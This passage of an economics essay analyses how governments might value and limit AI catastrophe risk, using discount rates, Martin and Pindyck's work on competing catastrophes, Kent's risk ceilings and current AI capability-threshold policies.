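The guidance has changed twice in recent years. According to Robinson's *Guidance is not enough*, OMB finished updating Circular A-4 in November 2023, and the Trump administration rescinded the update in January 2025. The 2003 version then applied again. OMB director Vought (2025) also revoked the 2023 guidance on analysing federal programmes and reinstated the 1992 version in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*.

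The 1992 version uses a standard discount rate of 7% a year. If the AI catastrophe is 30 years away, preventing it is worth about an eighth as much at that rate as preventing one now. The testing programme would then have to lower the danger by about 0.08 points at λ = 100, instead of 0.01. An agency following the official method could therefore reject a programme that would pass easily at a lower rate.

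### Other catastrophes compete for the same money

So far the analyst has considered AI alone. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that considering each danger alone can lead to bad decisions when the sums are large, even if she values each one correctly.

In their simplest example, consumption is 1 today, and two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society averts them. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, today and in the future. With η = 2 and no discounting, welfare is the sum of −1/C over the two periods.

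| Society averts | Consumption today | Future consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

While both catastrophes threaten, society would pay 40% of its consumption to avert either one. If averting each one costs 35%, both projects pass a cost-benefit test on their own, yet society does best by averting only one. Averting the first makes the future richer, so preventing a further loss is less urgent. Averting the second is then worth only 33% of consumption, less than the 35% it costs.

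Dealing with the worst danger first can also be a mistake. In another of their examples, averting the largest of three catastrophes costs a third of consumption and is worth half of it. Averting either of the others costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. The best policy is to avert the two smaller ones and live with the largest, because averting both gives more benefit for almost the same sacrifice. Society should choose the largest only if it could avert just one.

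This matters even for a programme that costs only 1% of consumption a year. Under Martin and Pindyck's rule with η = 2, if society already averts a catastrophe that is worth 60% of consumption to avert, the programme must be worth about 2.5% a year to justify its cost. Many small projects can also add up. If each costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, society should carry out about 17 of them at η = 2 and only nine at η = 3, however many dangers remain.

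Unlike extinction, the catastrophes in this model make people poorer and can happen again. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 10% chance of killing everyone. Removing the first raises the chance of survival from 81% to 90%, and removing the second raises it from 90% to 100%. The second removal is worth slightly more because, with the first danger gone, people are more likely to be alive to benefit. The argument against averting everything is therefore weaker for extinction, although paying for one measure still makes paying for the next a greater sacrifice. In their later work on catastrophes that kill, Martin and Pindyck similarly found that the risk of pandemics makes people willing to pay significantly more to reduce risks to consumption.

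A measure may also reduce several dangers at once. Martin and Pindyck's example is a policy against nuclear terrorism that also helps prevent bioterrorism. Tests that stop AI systems from helping people make biological weapons would similarly reduce the danger from pandemics, so an analyst who credits them only with preventing AI takeover would undervalue them.

### Risks that the measure creates

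The testing programme might delay AI that would save lives. Jones's illustrative figures, in which AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, imply that each week of delay adds about 0.01 percentage points to everyone's chance of death. At λ = 100, that is as bad as losing 1% of a year's consumption. If the tests delayed AI by a month, they would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.05 percentage points to break even, five times the original figure.

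A higher λ hardly changes this figure if it applies to both kinds of death, because it also increases the loss from delay. The figure falls if only extinction gets the higher value. Suppose an analyst sets λ at 1,000 for extinction, because extinction would prevent future generations from existing, but keeps it at 100 for people who die waiting for AI. A month's delay then raises the break-even reduction from 0.001 to only about 0.005 points.

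Delay can also affect the danger itself. In the Australian Treasury's lecture, Leigh treats the probability of extinction as rising with dangerous capability and falling with defensive capacity. AI adds to both, since better modelling can help people design vaccines as well as pathogens. Slowing all AI research could therefore reduce one danger while leaving the world less prepared for another. Using tests to hold back only dangerous systems avoids much of this problem, if testers can tell which systems are dangerous.

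Leigh wants economists to ask how each new technology affects the yearly risk of extinction as well as output. They should ask the same about safety measures. For example, if strict tests in one country pushed developers to move to a country with none, the tests could cost money and also raise the risk.

### Setting a ceiling on the probability

A government could avoid many of these calculations by deciding what probability of catastrophe it will accept and then finding the cheapest way to stay below it. This replaces cost-benefit analysis with cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the costs of ways to reach a given goal. OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* allows this method when policymakers have already decided that the benefits must be provided.

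With a ceiling, analysts don't have to agree on λ each time they compare two measures, and a limit known beforehand is harder to relax when a developer is eager to release a system. After a dispute about particle colliders, the physicist Adrian Kent argued for agreeing on limits early in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). Some people had feared that a new collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but they also used astronomical evidence to put upper bounds on the risk, and described those bounds as reassuring.

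One of the bounds was 1 in 50 million over ten years. With 6 billion people alive, that allowed up to 120 expected deaths, though the true risk may well have been zero. Kent thought no government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The physicists had judged the probability small without considering how many people the event would kill.

To find a better limit, Kent used British radiation rules, under which a yearly risk above 1 in a million of killing about five people was unacceptable. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be about 1 in 10^15 a year. Kent estimated that counting future generations multiplies the lives lost by another 10 million, which lowers the limit to 1 in 10^22 a year.

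Others would compare a new danger with natural ones. On one view, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth, which happens about once in 100 million years. This limit is 10^14 times looser than Kent's strictest ceiling. The choice between them depends largely on how bad extinction is and whether future people count, the same questions that make λ so hard to set.

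Kent's ceilings would also rule out the AI systems in the example. Even if the 1% danger were spread over a century, the yearly risk would be about 100 billion times the looser of the two. No safety test could show that a new system meets such a limit, so complying would mean not building it. Kent accepts that strict limits might delay or prevent some valuable experiments. He also grants that critics are partly right to say a ceiling leaves out benefits, since an experiment might lead to a discovery that saves many lives.

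Even a moderate ceiling implies a value for λ. Suppose the government will accept a 0.1% chance of AI catastrophe and has three options.

| Programme | Cost, as a share of one year's consumption | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tests | 1% | 0.5% |
| Strict tests | 5% | 0.1% |
| Strict tests and constant monitoring | 8% | 0.05% |

The government should choose strict tests, the cheapest option that meets the ceiling. By the break-even formula, moving from basic to strict tests is worthwhile only if λ is above about 11, and adding monitoring is worthwhile if λ is above about 69. Choosing strict tests without monitoring therefore implies a λ between about 11 and 69. Value-of-life studies give a higher range, so a cost-benefit analyst using them would add monitoring. A ceiling can thus be less cautious than the method it replaces, which is a reason to calculate the implied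 λ before adopting one.

### Limits on what AI systems can do

Developers and lawmakers have mostly set limits on the capabilities of AI systems rather than on the probability of catastrophe. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set thresholds for abilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Once a system reached a threshold, OpenAI required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers to define in advance the levels of risk they will accept, mainly in terms of capabilities.

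California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. Like the top category in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, this definition has no upper limit, so it puts a disaster that kills 51 people in the same category as one that kills everyone.

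Capability limits are easier to check than probabilities, since testers can observe whether a system helps someone make a weapon. But none of these three documents gives a number for the acceptable chance of catastrophe. Someone still has to decide when safeguards are sufficient, and that decision implies a probability and a value for λ, even if nobody writes them down.

The OpenAI framework also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This resembles the argument that a new danger is acceptable if it is small beside existing ones. But several developers can use the same argument. If ten developers each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1%, the same as the risk before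 testing in the example.
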